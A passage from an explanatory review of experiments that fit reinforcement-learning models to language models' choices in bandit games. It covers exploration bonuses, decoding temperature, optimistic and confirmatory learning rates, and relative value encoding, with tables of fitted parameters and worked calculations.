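| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 19.7 | 0.10 | −4.19 | 2,551 |
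| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 0.11 | −2.93 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 14.0 | 0.14 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.68 | 1.40 | 14.7 | 0.06 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

In the stationary task, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini resemble the two players in the worked example. With the plain softmax rule, they look about equally noisy, with inverse temperatures of 0.24 and 0.23. Adding the uncertainty bonus raises DeepSeek-R1's inverse temperature to 0.53, with a bonus of 2.0, while GPT-4o-mini's stays low, at 0.21. The bonus also clearly improves predictions of DeepSeek-R1's choices but barely changes those for GPT-4o-mini. Much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent noise was therefore a preference for the less familiar machine.

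Thinking raised the bonus in every stationary comparison. It brought Gemini 2.5 Flash almost exactly to the human level and several other models well past it, though GPT-4o-mini's bonus rose only slightly from zero. The extra exploration usually didn't help. Regret rose when Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 thought aloud, and when o3-mini thought harder. The average gap between the two machines is about 11.3 points, so a player who tries each once and then always picks correctly loses about that much per game, roughly what people lost. Ten rounds leave little time to recover the points lost to any further checking. When Zhang and colleagues extended the games to 300 rounds, the models with advanced reasoning came close to the UCB algorithm's regret.

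Another fitted rule allows choices to follow the value difference more closely as total uncertainty falls. People's choices showed this effect, and those of DeepSeek-R1 and high-effort o3-mini showed it more strongly. The effect was near zero or reversed for the three direct-answer models when they did not think aloud. Useful random exploration should shrink as a model learns, but the noise in these models' choices did not.

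In the drifting task, the bonus was positive for people and negative for every language model. Thinking still cut regret sharply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking does not produce effective directed exploration in an environment this complex.

The last row of the table complicates that conclusion. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds an explicit bonus to options it has tried less often, yet its fitted bonus in the drifting task is −9.98. This is probably because the fitted Kalman filter includes the drift, so its uncertainty about a neglected machine grows every round, while UCB averages all past rewards as if the machines never changed. When UCB stops choosing a machine that once paid badly, the fit treats this as avoidance of an increasingly uncertain option.

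Language models may have done the same. Their prompt described "uncertain rewards over time" but did not say that the averages would move. The rate at which UCB and the language models chose the machine with the best record peaked around round 50, while people's rate stayed fairly steady. The negative bonus is good evidence that the language models neglected machines they should have rechecked, but it does not establish that they avoided uncertainty itself. Telling them about the drift and refitting the cognitive model to their choices would help settle this.

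The size of $\varphi$ can be misleading even when nothing drifts. Zhang and colleagues simulated an algorithm that chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the option with the highest average, without using uncertainty. As the random share rose from 10% to 90%, the fitted $\beta$ fell steadily, as it should, but $\varphi$ went from −4.5 to 27. Uncertainty affects choice through the product $\beta\varphi$, so $\varphi$ can become very large when $\beta$ is very small. In the drifting task, that product is 0.15 for people and between −0.26 and −0.75 for the language models, so people and models still differ in sign. GPT-4o-mini's $\varphi$ appears to decline with thinking, but its product moves towards zero, from −0.75 to −0.46.

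### Failures to explore, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Concern about exploration in language models began with *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). The study offered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Across combinations of 32 prompt designs and different temperatures, only one configuration explored reliably. It used GPT-4 at temperature 0, with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, summarised the history as counts and averages, and required step-by-step reasoning.

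Most of the other configurations got stuck on worse buttons. In a 500-round test of GPT-4 with the basic prompt, over 60% of the runs chose the best button only a handful of times. Other configurations failed because they kept choosing all the buttons about equally often. When the successful prompt listed the raw history instead of a summary, the share of runs that never chose the best button in the second half rose from 3% to 12%.

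These models were from 2023, and later ones do better on simple bandits, as the 300-round results show. Work from 2026 studies larger search problems, where exploration is still a weakness. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, propose batches of experiments. The researchers split each choice into the candidate's predicted value and the uncertainty of that prediction, much as the bandit rule does. The language models picked candidates with lower uncertainty than those picked by standard statistical search methods, and turning reasoning on did not help.

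That uncertainty comes from the analysts' own statistical model, so the drifting-task problem could arise here too. But Akke and colleagues also measured each proposal's distance from the candidates already in the prompt, which requires no learning model, and found that the proposals clustered close to those candidates. The reasoning traces mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but choices were no more novel when the stated intention to explore was stronger. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration. In a simpler evidence-gathering game, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that extended reasoning improved inference much more than it improved the choice of what to sample.

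Models can err toward either too much retesting or too little. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the record of past measurements in the prompt. On an artificial landscape, Opus 4.7 spent 75% of its measurements retesting candidates, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. Simple scripted strategies spent between 23% and 38%, and all found better candidates than any of the models.

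Retesting also provides information, so a high share of retests doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores uncertainty. For three models that retested too much, including Opus 4.7, the main problem was coming up with alternatives. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their retesting, while giving them an organized summary of past readings hardly changed it. Bandit tasks always supply that list, so they cannot reveal this weakness.

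Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informative option labels made models explore less. Exploring less improved results when the labels pointed to the better options and badly hurt results when the labels did not. An exploration bonus fitted to a game with neutral letters as labels may therefore not carry over to one with meaningful names.

### What decoding temperature changes

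If a network's scores for the options were exactly $c[V(a)+\varphi S(a)]$, choices sampled at decoding temperature $T$ would have an inverse temperature of $c/T$ and the same $\varphi$. Raising the temperature would therefore add random exploration but no directed exploration. For the information-seeking player in the worked example, doubling $T$ would raise the chance of picking B from 31% to 40%, from 12% to 27%, and from 4% to 17% in the three cases. The largest increases come where B is at least as familiar as A.

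How much noise a higher temperature adds depends on the gap between the network's scores. With a gap of 10, the lower-scoring of two letters has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen at $T=1$ and a 1 in 150 chance at $T=2$. With a gap of 1, its chance rises from 27% to 38%. Ordinary temperature changes will therefore hardly affect the choices of a network that strongly favours one letter. Zhang and colleagues ran the direct-answer models at low, default and high temperatures, and found no systematic change in the fitted parameters on either task.

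In the similar test by Wang and colleagues, the fitted inverse temperature was nearly always stuck at its upper limit, and the top-p setting was a further weakness. In two of the four decoding configurations, they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up half the probability. With two letters to choose from, that normally leaves only one, so temperature has no effect on the choice.

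When temperature does affect choices, the result can look like exploration without being useful. At $T=2$ with one good planet and one poor one, Gemini-2.5 left a planet after 32% of its wins, and its average number of rewards per run fell to 50, from 74 at $T=0$. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid replies, but only about 2% of replies were invalid, which could directly account for about two lost rewards. Most of the loss must have other causes, mainly more visits to the poor planet.

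Noise can still help a model that would otherwise never explore. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds at several temperatures. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the model never chose the best option in the second half of 90% of runs, and at 1 this happened in 85% of runs. At 1.5, in every run, it chose that option at least once in the second half. It chose the best option in 68% of rounds at that temperature, compared with 82% for UCB.

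Gurjar and colleagues point out that temperature acts on tokens, whereas exploration concerns actions. If a reply is a sentence or a chain of reasoning, more randomness may change the wording without changing the choice, or make the reply invalid. The effect on exploration therefore depends on where the randomness enters. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built an agent modelled on Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest value. The draws vary more for options with little evidence, which makes the agent more likely to try them. Raising the temperature of the language model that makes the draws brought the agent's exploration closer to that of true Thompson sampling.

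## Unequal learning from good and bad outcomes

If good results raise a player's estimate of an option's value a lot and bad results barely lower it, the option can keep looking best through a long run of losses. A player who keeps choosing one option may therefore be learning unequally from good and bad results, rather than avoiding noise or lacking curiosity. The standard Rescorla-Wagner model cannot represent this unequal learning because it moves the estimate by the same fraction of every prediction error.

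Asymmetric updating gives the model two learning rates, one for each sign of the prediction error $\delta_t = r_t - V_t(a)$:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \begin{cases}\alpha^+\,\delta_t & \text{if } \delta_t > 0\\ \alpha^-\,\delta_t & \text{if } \delta_t < 0\end{cases}$$

If the two rates are equal, this is the standard model. If $\alpha^+$ is larger, psychologists call the learning optimistic or say it has a positivity bias. In a game where each play either wins or loses, $\alpha^+$ is in effect the learning rate for wins and $\alpha^-$ the learning rate for losses.

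Some experiments also show the player what the other option would have paid. The model then needs values for four learning rates:

| | Better than expected | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | $\alpha_c^+$ (supports the choice) | $\alpha_c^-$ (speaks against it) |
| Unchosen option | $\alpha_u^+$ (speaks against it) | $\alpha_u^-$ (supports the choice) |

A win on the chosen machine and a loss on the unchosen one are both evidence that the player chose well. The confirmation model therefore merges the four learning rates into two, a confirmatory rate for $\alpha_c^+$ and $\alpha_u^-$ and a disconfirmatory rate for $\alpha_c^-$ and $\alpha_u^+$. Learning is confirmatory when the confirmatory rate is the higher of the two.

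### The human experiments

In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017), people chose between pairs of symbols that each had a 25% or 75% chance of winning 50 cents. When they didn't win, 50 of the people got nothing and another 35 lost 50 cents. The first group's average learning rates were 0.36 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.22 for worse-than-expected ones. The second group's were 0.45 and 0.18.

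Those averages combine two groups of people. By BIC, a model with a single learning rate fit 25 of the first 50 participants better, and their two fitted rates were nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.41. The other 25 had rates of 0.27 and 0.04, so they differed mainly in learning very slowly from losses. They also chose more consistently. When both symbols paid 25% of the time, they favored one of them more strongly, but when one symbol was better, they chose it about as often as the first group did.

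Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, ran a similar task with two groups of 20 people and showed the second group both outcomes. People in that group learned more from good surprises about the option they chose and from bad surprises about the one they didn't. The confirmation model, which has one learning rate for those two cases and another for the opposite two, had the lowest BIC, at 155.0, against 162.0 for the four-rate model and 179.1 for a single rate. A model with one rate for all good news and another for all bad news did worst, at 180.7, so people did not simply give good news more weight. The confirmation model also did better than one with perseveration, a tendency to repeat choices that can look like asymmetric learning.

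Valérian Chambon and colleagues then asked whether the confirmation bias depends on the player making the choice. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments that mixed free and forced choices. The bias appeared only for free choices, whether rewards were frequent or rare. A review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports the same asymmetry across several settings and species.

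### Three experiments on Claude v1.3

Schubert and colleagues gave Claude v1.3 text versions of these tasks. Their first experiment followed Lefebvre and colleagues' design and showed Claude only the outcome of the machine it chose. There were four casinos with two machines each, and the machines' chances of winning were 25% and 25%, 25% and 75%, 75% and 25%, and 75% and 75%. A win paid 50 cents and a loss paid nothing. In each of 50 runs, Claude visited every casino 24 times, in random order.

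Compared with the single-rate model, the model with two learning rates had an average posterior probability of 0.93. The fitted rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones, a much wider gap than in people.

Claude's average regret in this game fell from 9 cents on the first visit to 5 cents on the last, which is only a little better than chance. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 12.5 cents per visit in the two casinos with unequal machines and zero in the others, or about 6 cents overall.

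The second experiment followed Chambon and colleagues. Each of 24 runs had 16 separate blocks of 40 visits to a single casino, whose two machines had win rates of either 90% and 60% or 40% and 10%. Claude gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. In half the blocks, the history also showed what Claude would have earned on the other machine. This information lowered final regret from 0.07 points to 0.02. Claude played well here, since random choice would have produced a regret of 0.30.

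When Claude saw the outcomes of both machines, its fitted learning rates showed the human pattern. It learned more from good surprises on the machine it had chosen and more from bad surprises on the other. The confirmation model, which merges the four learning rates into two, had an average posterior probability of 0.92 when compared with the four-rate version.

The third experiment tested whether it mattered who made the choice. In six of the 12 blocks, Claude's 40 choices alternated irregularly with 40 visits by another player. The history recorded these visits in lines such as "someone else played Machine H and received 1.0 point". The other player visited the two machines equally often, and these visits did not count towards Claude's score.

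For Claude's own choices, the learning rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. A single rate was enough for the other player's outcomes. The model with one rate for those outcomes had an average posterior probability of 0.77 against a model with two. This is moderate support, because BIC favours the smaller model by default. With 240 free choices per run, the average would have been about 0.94 if the extra rate had never improved the fit, so the extra rate did improve the fit in some runs.

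Schubert and colleagues conclude that Claude's asymmetry depended on agency, meaning whether the prompt presented a choice as Claude's own. But Claude's visits also differed from the other player's in which machines they covered, since the other player sampled both equally while Claude mostly played its favourite. With a language model, an experimenter could run a cleaner test by keeping one history fixed, changing only "you" to "someone else", and comparing the next choices.

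### What rates of 0.87 and 0.10 would do

Taken literally, the learning rates from the first experiment describe a strange learner, one that after a single win on a machine would need six losses in a row before an untried machine looked better. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and each machine starts at a value of 0.5, the average reward. One win raises a machine's value to 0.935. Each loss then lowers the current value by a tenth, so the value is still 0.552 after five losses and drops just below the starting point, to 0.497, after the sixth. On a poor machine that pays 25% of the time, the chance that the next six plays all lose is only 18%.

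Over many plays, the value settles where the average upward and downward steps cancel. A machine that wins with probability $p$ moves up by $\alpha^+(1-V)$ after a win and down by $\alpha^- V$ after a loss, so

$$p\,\alpha^+(1-V) = (1-p)\,\alpha^- V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V^* = \frac{p\,\alpha^+}{p\,\alpha^+ + (1-p)\,\alpha^-}$$

With equal rates, $V^*$ is simply $p$. Otherwise it depends on the ratio of the two rates.

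| True chance of winning | People (0.36 and 0.22) | Claude, third experiment (0.35 and 0.08) | Claude, first experiment (0.87 and 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In the last column, a machine that pays a quarter of the time is valued as if it paid about three quarters of the time. This overestimate does no harm by itself, because the machines stay in the right order, but the gaps between their values change. Where rewards are scarce, asymmetry can help. Machines that win 40% and 10% of the time end up with values 0.36 apart, slightly more than the true difference of 0.30. But machines that win 90% and 60% of the time end up only 0.06 apart, so a slightly noisy player would often confuse them.

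### The case that the asymmetry is rational

Schubert and colleagues suggest that unequal learning may be a good strategy rather than a defect. To test this, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to earn as much as possible on bandit tasks like these. Reinforcement learning adjusted the networks' weights over 5,000 training episodes, each with newly drawn win probabilities. They then froze the weights and had the networks play the three experimental tasks, so any learning during play was in-context.

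These networks earned more than both Claude and people, and the fits to their choices showed the same three patterns. In the first task, the two-rate model had a posterior probability of 0.99. In the second, the asymmetry reversed for the unchosen option. In the third, the asymmetry was confined to the networks' own choices, and the model with a single rate for the other player's outcomes had a posterior probability of 0.85. Because training of this kind can produce nearly optimal play, Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks.

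The discounting of future rewards in training weakens the comparison a little. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 20%. In the four-casino task, the next visit to the same casino came four steps later on average, which left about 41% of the value. Compared with training on total winnings, the actual goal, this rewarded the networks less for finding out which machine was better.

A second argument comes from simulations of the learning model. Simulated players with a choice-confirmation bias earned the most on the same tasks, and their results varied less, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, a summary from LNC2, the Paris laboratory behind the Chambon study.

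The formula for long-run value shows how this can happen when the player sees both outcomes. For example, two machines might win 75% and 25% of the time, with a confirmatory rate of 0.3 and a disconfirmatory rate of 0.1. While the player stays with the better machine, its value approaches 0.90 and the other's approaches 0.10, so the bias increases the difference between them from the true 0.5 to 0.8. With an inverse temperature of 3, this raises the chance of picking the better machine from 82% to 92%, partly offsetting the noise in the player's choices.

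The same arithmetic shows that the bias helps only up to a point. If the player starts out on the worse machine, both values approach 0.5, so the player has no reason to stay there. The values balance only when the confirmatory rate is exactly three times the other. At six times, the worse machine's value would settle at 0.67 and the better one's at 0.33, and the player could stay with the wrong machine despite seeing every outcome of both. This is consistent with the title result of *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*.

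### An unbiased learner that looks biased

The fitted asymmetry need not be a real feature of how the player updates, though both arguments assume it is. Godara (2025) showed this in *Bias or Optimality?* by simulating an ideal Bayesian player in a two-armed bandit where the outcomes of both arms are visible. This player treats good and bad outcomes alike, but its learning rate falls as outcomes accumulate and is $1/(n+2)$ for the $n$th outcome. When Godara fitted constant learning rates to the player's choices, the estimates showed both positivity bias and confirmation bias.

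An ideal learner rarely switches late in a run, because by then one more loss hardly changes its estimate. A biased learner also rarely switches, because its two values move apart. A fitted model with constant learning rates can therefore reproduce the ideal learner's infrequent switching only by making the rates unequal. Lowering the rate for losses reduces switching the most, since the player would stay after a win anyway.

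A trained transformer that plays nearly optimally should behave much like a Bayesian learner, and this kind of fit makes a Bayesian learner look asymmetric even though its updates are not. The transformer result is therefore at least as much evidence that the fit mislabels skilful play as that biased updating is rational. Godara also points out a related problem with the simulations that favour bias, which compare biased learners with unbiased ones whose learning rate never falls. A bias may help a learner with a constant rate without working better than a falling rate would.

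Over 24 outcomes from one machine, the ideal falling learning rate averages 0.098, almost the same as Claude's fitted rate of 0.10 for losses. Claude's slow response to losses is therefore about what careful counting would produce. The fitted rate of 0.87 for wins is the anomaly, and the fitting method may have inflated it. Suppose Claude returned to a machine 95% of the time after its first win. With rewards coded in dollars, a learning rate of 0.87 for wins would put the machine's estimated value 22 cents ahead, and an inverse temperature of 13.5 would produce that return rate. With a learning rate of 0.3, the lead would be 7.5 cents and the inverse temperature would have to be 39. The prior that Schubert and colleagues used makes 39 much less likely than 13.5, so it pushes the fit towards the high learning rate even where both settings fit the choices about equally well.

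Skilful play does not fully explain the asymmetry, though, because in the first experiment Claude barely beat chance and an ideal learner would have done better. Something else that makes Claude stick with early winners, such as a tendency to repeat its choices, may account for part of the asymmetry.

Godara also refitted data from Palminteri and colleagues' second group. The Bayesian model had an average BIC of 22.1 against 23.3 for the confirmation model, and it described most people best. The confirmation model predicted the choices better, but its two additional parameters added 6.4 points to its BIC and its better predictions lowered it by only 5.2. Judging by the scores, each fit covered 24 choices. With twice as many choices and the same advantage per choice, the confirmation model would have the lower BIC. Godara suggests that a combination of some bias and a falling learning rate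 may describe people better, and does not conclude that they are Bayesian.

The two models predict different values for the machines at the end of a run, and Godara proposes a test based on this difference. The experimenter introduces a new machine whose chance of winning lies between the two predicted values for an old one, and asks the player to choose between them. For Claude, the old machine could be one that pays 25% of the time, which an asymmetric learner would value at about 0.74 and a counting learner at about 0.25. If the new machine pays half the time, the asymmetric learner would keep the old one and the counting learner would switch. The player should not learn about the new machine by playing it, because asymmetric learning would inflate its value too, to about 0.90. With a language model, the prompt can state the odds instead.

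### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) again found confirmatory learning, using five bandit tasks and models from roughly the same generation as Claude v1.3. Evidence on newer models is mixed.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran the closest test in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 choose between two planets for 250 rounds, 200 times under each of two schedules. Every visit won or lost 100 coins. The planets' chances of a win were 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%, and the prompt warned that the better planet could change several times. The chances changed once the model had made 7 of its last 10 choices in line with the current target, or after 16 rounds if it had not. One schedule went through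 the three pairs of chances in a fixed order, and the other picked the next pair at random.

Wang and colleagues fitted the two-rate model and an extended version. The extended version also updates the value of the planet the player did not visit, by a smaller amount, as if that planet had given the opposite result. Both updates favour the chosen planet after a win and the other planet after a loss, so the two rates work like a confirmatory and a disconfirmatory rate. The table gives the estimates for the random schedule, beside human data from a similar task.

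| Player | Two-rate model: wins | Two-rate model: losses | Extended model: wins | Extended model: losses | Switches after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 21% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 50% |

The asymmetry replicates clearly in DeepSeek-V3.2 and less strongly in GPT-5.2. Under the first cognitive model, Gemini 3 Flash learns equally fast from wins and losses, but under the second it learns more than twice as fast from wins. Both models are fitted to the same choices, so whether Gemini learns asymmetrically depends on which model describes those choices better, and the paper reports no scores that would show this.

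The estimates for wins are also unstable. In the two-rate model, DeepSeek's estimated learning rate for wins was 0.42 under the fixed schedule, three times as high as under the random schedule, while its inverse temperature was less than half as high. Wang and colleagues explain that either a high learning rate for wins or a high inverse temperature can account for a player that nearly always stays after winning. The learning rate for losses was about 0.03 under both schedules, so slow learning from losses is the firmer finding, as it was for Lefebvre and colleagues' optimistic group.

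Schubert and colleagues had left open whether language models would still learn asymmetrically when doing so hurts their performance. DeepSeek did, winning only 84 of 250 rounds under the fixed schedule, where tossing a coin would win about 125. After a reversal, it kept choosing the planet it had previously favoured for almost 20 rounds on average. This task penalizes persistence unusually heavily because the better planet changes soon after the player finds it. Even so, Gemini won 126 rounds and GPT-5.2 won 120 under the same schedule, and all three models did better under the random one.

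A model with no asymmetry can also fit similar behaviour. In their earlier study of bandits with fixed odds, Wang and colleagues explained rare switching after losses with a single low learning rate, between 0.09 and 0.33 depending on the condition, and a very high inverse temperature. They started both options at a value of zero, so an option that has won once always stays above one that has never won, however many losses follow. Schubert and colleagues started values at the average reward, so losses can push an option below an untried one. Their fit therefore has to lower the learning rate for losses to explain a player that stays through many of them, while a fit that starts at zero does not. Fitting both versions to the same runs would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the choice of starting value.

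Bad outcomes can also affect a model's choices more than good ones, depending on how they are presented to the model. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 recent models a choice between two tools, along with a record of at least 180 past runs of each, the result of the latest run, and a saved note. When the better tool had just failed by chance and the note was irrelevant, the models picked the worse tool only 0.4% of the time. This rose to 11.6% when the note was a lesson that the same model had written about the failure. Lessons written after the worse tool succeeded by chance had almost no such effect.

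The instructions for writing the lessons explain part of this difference. The instructions after a failure were to write recovery procedures, which invites a recommendation to change something. The figure fell to 3.1% with one neutral instruction for both outcomes and permission to say that nothing needed to change. The effect was also much larger when the record did not specify that failures were independent, in which case a recent failure could reasonably suggest a current fault. Nakayashiki found a clear effect in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and little or none in the five Claude and GPT models.

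## Relative value: outcomes judged against the alternatives on offer

A player can update its estimates correctly and still choose badly if it distorts the reward before learning from it. One common distortion is to judge an outcome relative to the alternative. A payoff of $21 seems poor when the alternative pays $24, and $18 seems good when the alternative pays $15, so a player that learns from these impressions may later prefer the $18 option to the $21 one. People do this. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred one option to another that paid $15 more on average, because the first had been the better of its original pair.

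### Rescaling the reward

Analysts represent this distortion with a value function that mixes two scales:

$$v(x) = (1-\omega)\,x^{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x^{\text{rel}}$$

The absolute term $x^{\text{abs}}$ rescales reward $x$ to between 0 and 1 using the smallest and largest rewards of the whole game so far, and the relative term $x^{\text{rel}}$ does the same using those of the current round. With two options, the better outcome of a round has a relative value of 1 and the worse has 0, whether they differ by one dollar or twenty. The relative encoding weight $\omega$ sets how much each term contributes to $v(x)$, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule then uses instead of $x$.

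Suppose eight slot machines come in four fixed pairs, and the player sees both outcomes every round. Ignoring small variations in payoff, the learned values settle at these levels:

| Machine | Always paired with | $\omega = 0$ | $\omega = 0.1$ | $\omega = 0.25$ | $\omega = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $18 | $15 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| $21 | $24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
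| $24 | $21 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| $27 | $30 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| $30 | $27 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| $33 | $36 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| $36 | $33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a weight of $\omega = 0.1$, all eight machines are still in the right order. At 0.25, the $18 machine ranks above the $21 machine but below the $27 one. At 0.5, it ranks above even the $33 machine. The order reverses for a $3 difference once $\omega$ passes 0.125, and for a $15 difference once it passes about 0.42.

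The same distortion helps with choices within the original pairs. The values of the $15 and $18 machines differ by 0.14 at $\omega = 0$ and by 0.36 at $\omega = 0.25$. With an inverse temperature of 10, the larger difference raises the chance of picking the better machine from 81% to 97%. Relative encoding should therefore improve choices within the original pairs and worsen some choices within new pairs.

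### Five tasks and two prompts

In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) tested this prediction on 2023 and early 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They adapted five bandit tasks from human studies. Each task began with 48 to 60 training rounds, in which the machines appeared only in fixed pairs, except in one task that also used groups of three. The record in the prompt listed the outcomes of every machine on offer. A transfer test then presented every possible pair of machines, without further feedback.

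One version of the prompt listed the outcomes neutrally, and the other also stated how they compared. The study had 1,200 runs, 30 for each combination of task, language model and prompt, all at a decoding temperature of 0.

The comparisons raised average accuracy from 0.746 to 0.815 in training but lowered it from 0.771 to 0.734 in the transfer test. The effects varied by model. GPT-4 gained nothing in training, where it was already close to perfect in most tasks, and Llama 2 did slightly better in the transfer test with the comparisons than without them.

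A drop in accuracy could come from any kind of mistake, so Hayes and colleagues also counted how often the models chose the machine with the higher relative value, the one that had usually paid more than its original partner. A perfect player would choose that machine only when it also pays more than the new alternative. The table shows the average across the four language models.

| Task | Perfect player | Neutral prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
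|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or losses of €1 or €0.10 | 62.5% | 64% | 78% |
| One point, with odds from 10% to 90% | 75% | 74% | 79% |
| Steady payoffs from $15 to $36 | 62.5% | 72% | 93% |
| Pairs and triplets, averaging $14 to $86 | 97% | 81% | 94% |
| Sure amounts and gambles | 50% | 58% | 72% |

With the neutral prompt, the rate was significantly above a perfect player's in the third and fifth tasks. With comparisons, it was significantly above in every task but the fourth. No bias could have shown up in the fourth task, because it had no pairings in which relative value favoured the poorer machine. In the first three tasks, careless choices pull the rate down towards 50%, so a model can be biased even when its rate is near the perfect player's.

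The steady-payoff task is the eight-machine game in the table of learned values, with payoffs that vary randomly by about a dollar. In six of its transfer pairings, relative value and actual payoff favor different machines. A rate of 93% means the models got at least four out of five of those pairings wrong. When the prompt included comparisons, all the models except GPT-4 strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one.

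GPT-4 had the strongest relative value bias overall but also the highest transfer accuracy, 0.847. Both can be true if its mistakes were concentrated in the conflicting pairings while the other models made mistakes across all pairings. In a smaller game with two pairs, GPT-4 chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only one of 57 valid runs.

The last task shows that relative encoding can cause errors even within a familiar pair. One machine always paid $26, and the other paid $27 four times out of five and $12 otherwise. The second machine paid more in most rounds but averaged only $24. People sometimes prefer a machine like this, and the language models did too. A relative score produces this preference because it gives paying $1 more than the alternative the same weight as paying $14 less.

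### Confirmatory learning as a partial substitute

To test whether explaining the choices required relative encoding, Hayes and colleagues fitted eight learning models. Each model had either absolute or mixed encoding, either one learning rate or separate confirmatory and disconfirmatory rates, and either one inverse temperature for the whole game or separate ones for training and transfer. Models with mixed encoding had the best BIC more often than models with absolute encoding in every task except the one with single points.

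With the full model, the average $\omega$ was 0.109 for the neutral prompt and 0.257 for the prompt with comparisons. Hayes and colleagues had reported 0.131 and 0.264 in the 2024 preprint, so the revision changed the size of the weights but not the conclusion. The confirmatory learning rate was 0.49 with the neutral prompt and 0.51 with comparisons, and the corresponding disconfirmatory rates were 0.16 and 0.18. In these fits, the wording mainly changed how the models valued a reward and had little effect on how fast they learned from it.

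The weight must be about 0.4 for the $18 machine to look better than the $33 one, but the average across tasks was only 0.257. If the fitted equations describe those choices at all, the weight in the steady-payoff task must have been well above that average.

The model with absolute encoding also reproduced some of the bias, because confirmatory learning can raise or lower a machine's value depending on which machine it is paired with. In the single-point task, for example, one pair wins 10% and 40% of the time, and the other wins 60% and 90%. If the player always chooses the better machine of each pair, wins are confirmatory for the 40% machine, and losses are confirmatory for the 60% machine, which the player passes over. With the fitted learning rates of 0.488 for confirmatory outcomes and 0.155 for the rest, the value of the 40% machine settles at about 0.68 and that of the 60% machine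 at about 0.32. The worse machine ends up with the higher value even though rewards are encoded in absolute terms, which is probably why absolute encoding was enough for that task.

Unequal learning rates can do this only if outcomes vary, because they give some of a machine's outcomes more weight than others. In the steady-payoff task, a machine that averages $18 nearly always pays between $16 and $20. With the same two rates, confirmatory learning would raise the long-run estimate for this machine by about 45 cents and lower the estimate for the $21 machine by about the same amount, leaving the $21 machine ahead by roughly $2. So absolute encoding can't explain a strong and lasting preference for the $18 machine, but a moderate $\omega$ can.

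Simulated data support the distinction. Hayes and colleagues generated choices from each of the eight learning models, then fitted all eight to those choices. BIC selected the correct model 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. When it was wrong, it usually selected a simpler model with the correct type of encoding.

### Rival explanations from human studies

Similar behaviour in people could have other causes. Touchard and Hayes, in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?*, gave 50 students nearly the same eight-option game and fitted the same value function. The students chose correctly in only 39% of the conflicting pairings, and mixed encoding best described 80% of the students. But in simulations, a player with purely absolute encoding could produce the same reversals if it added up rewards instead of averaging them and took in more outcomes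 from the options it chose. Eye tracking gave this explanation little support, since the students looked at chosen and unchosen outcomes about equally often.

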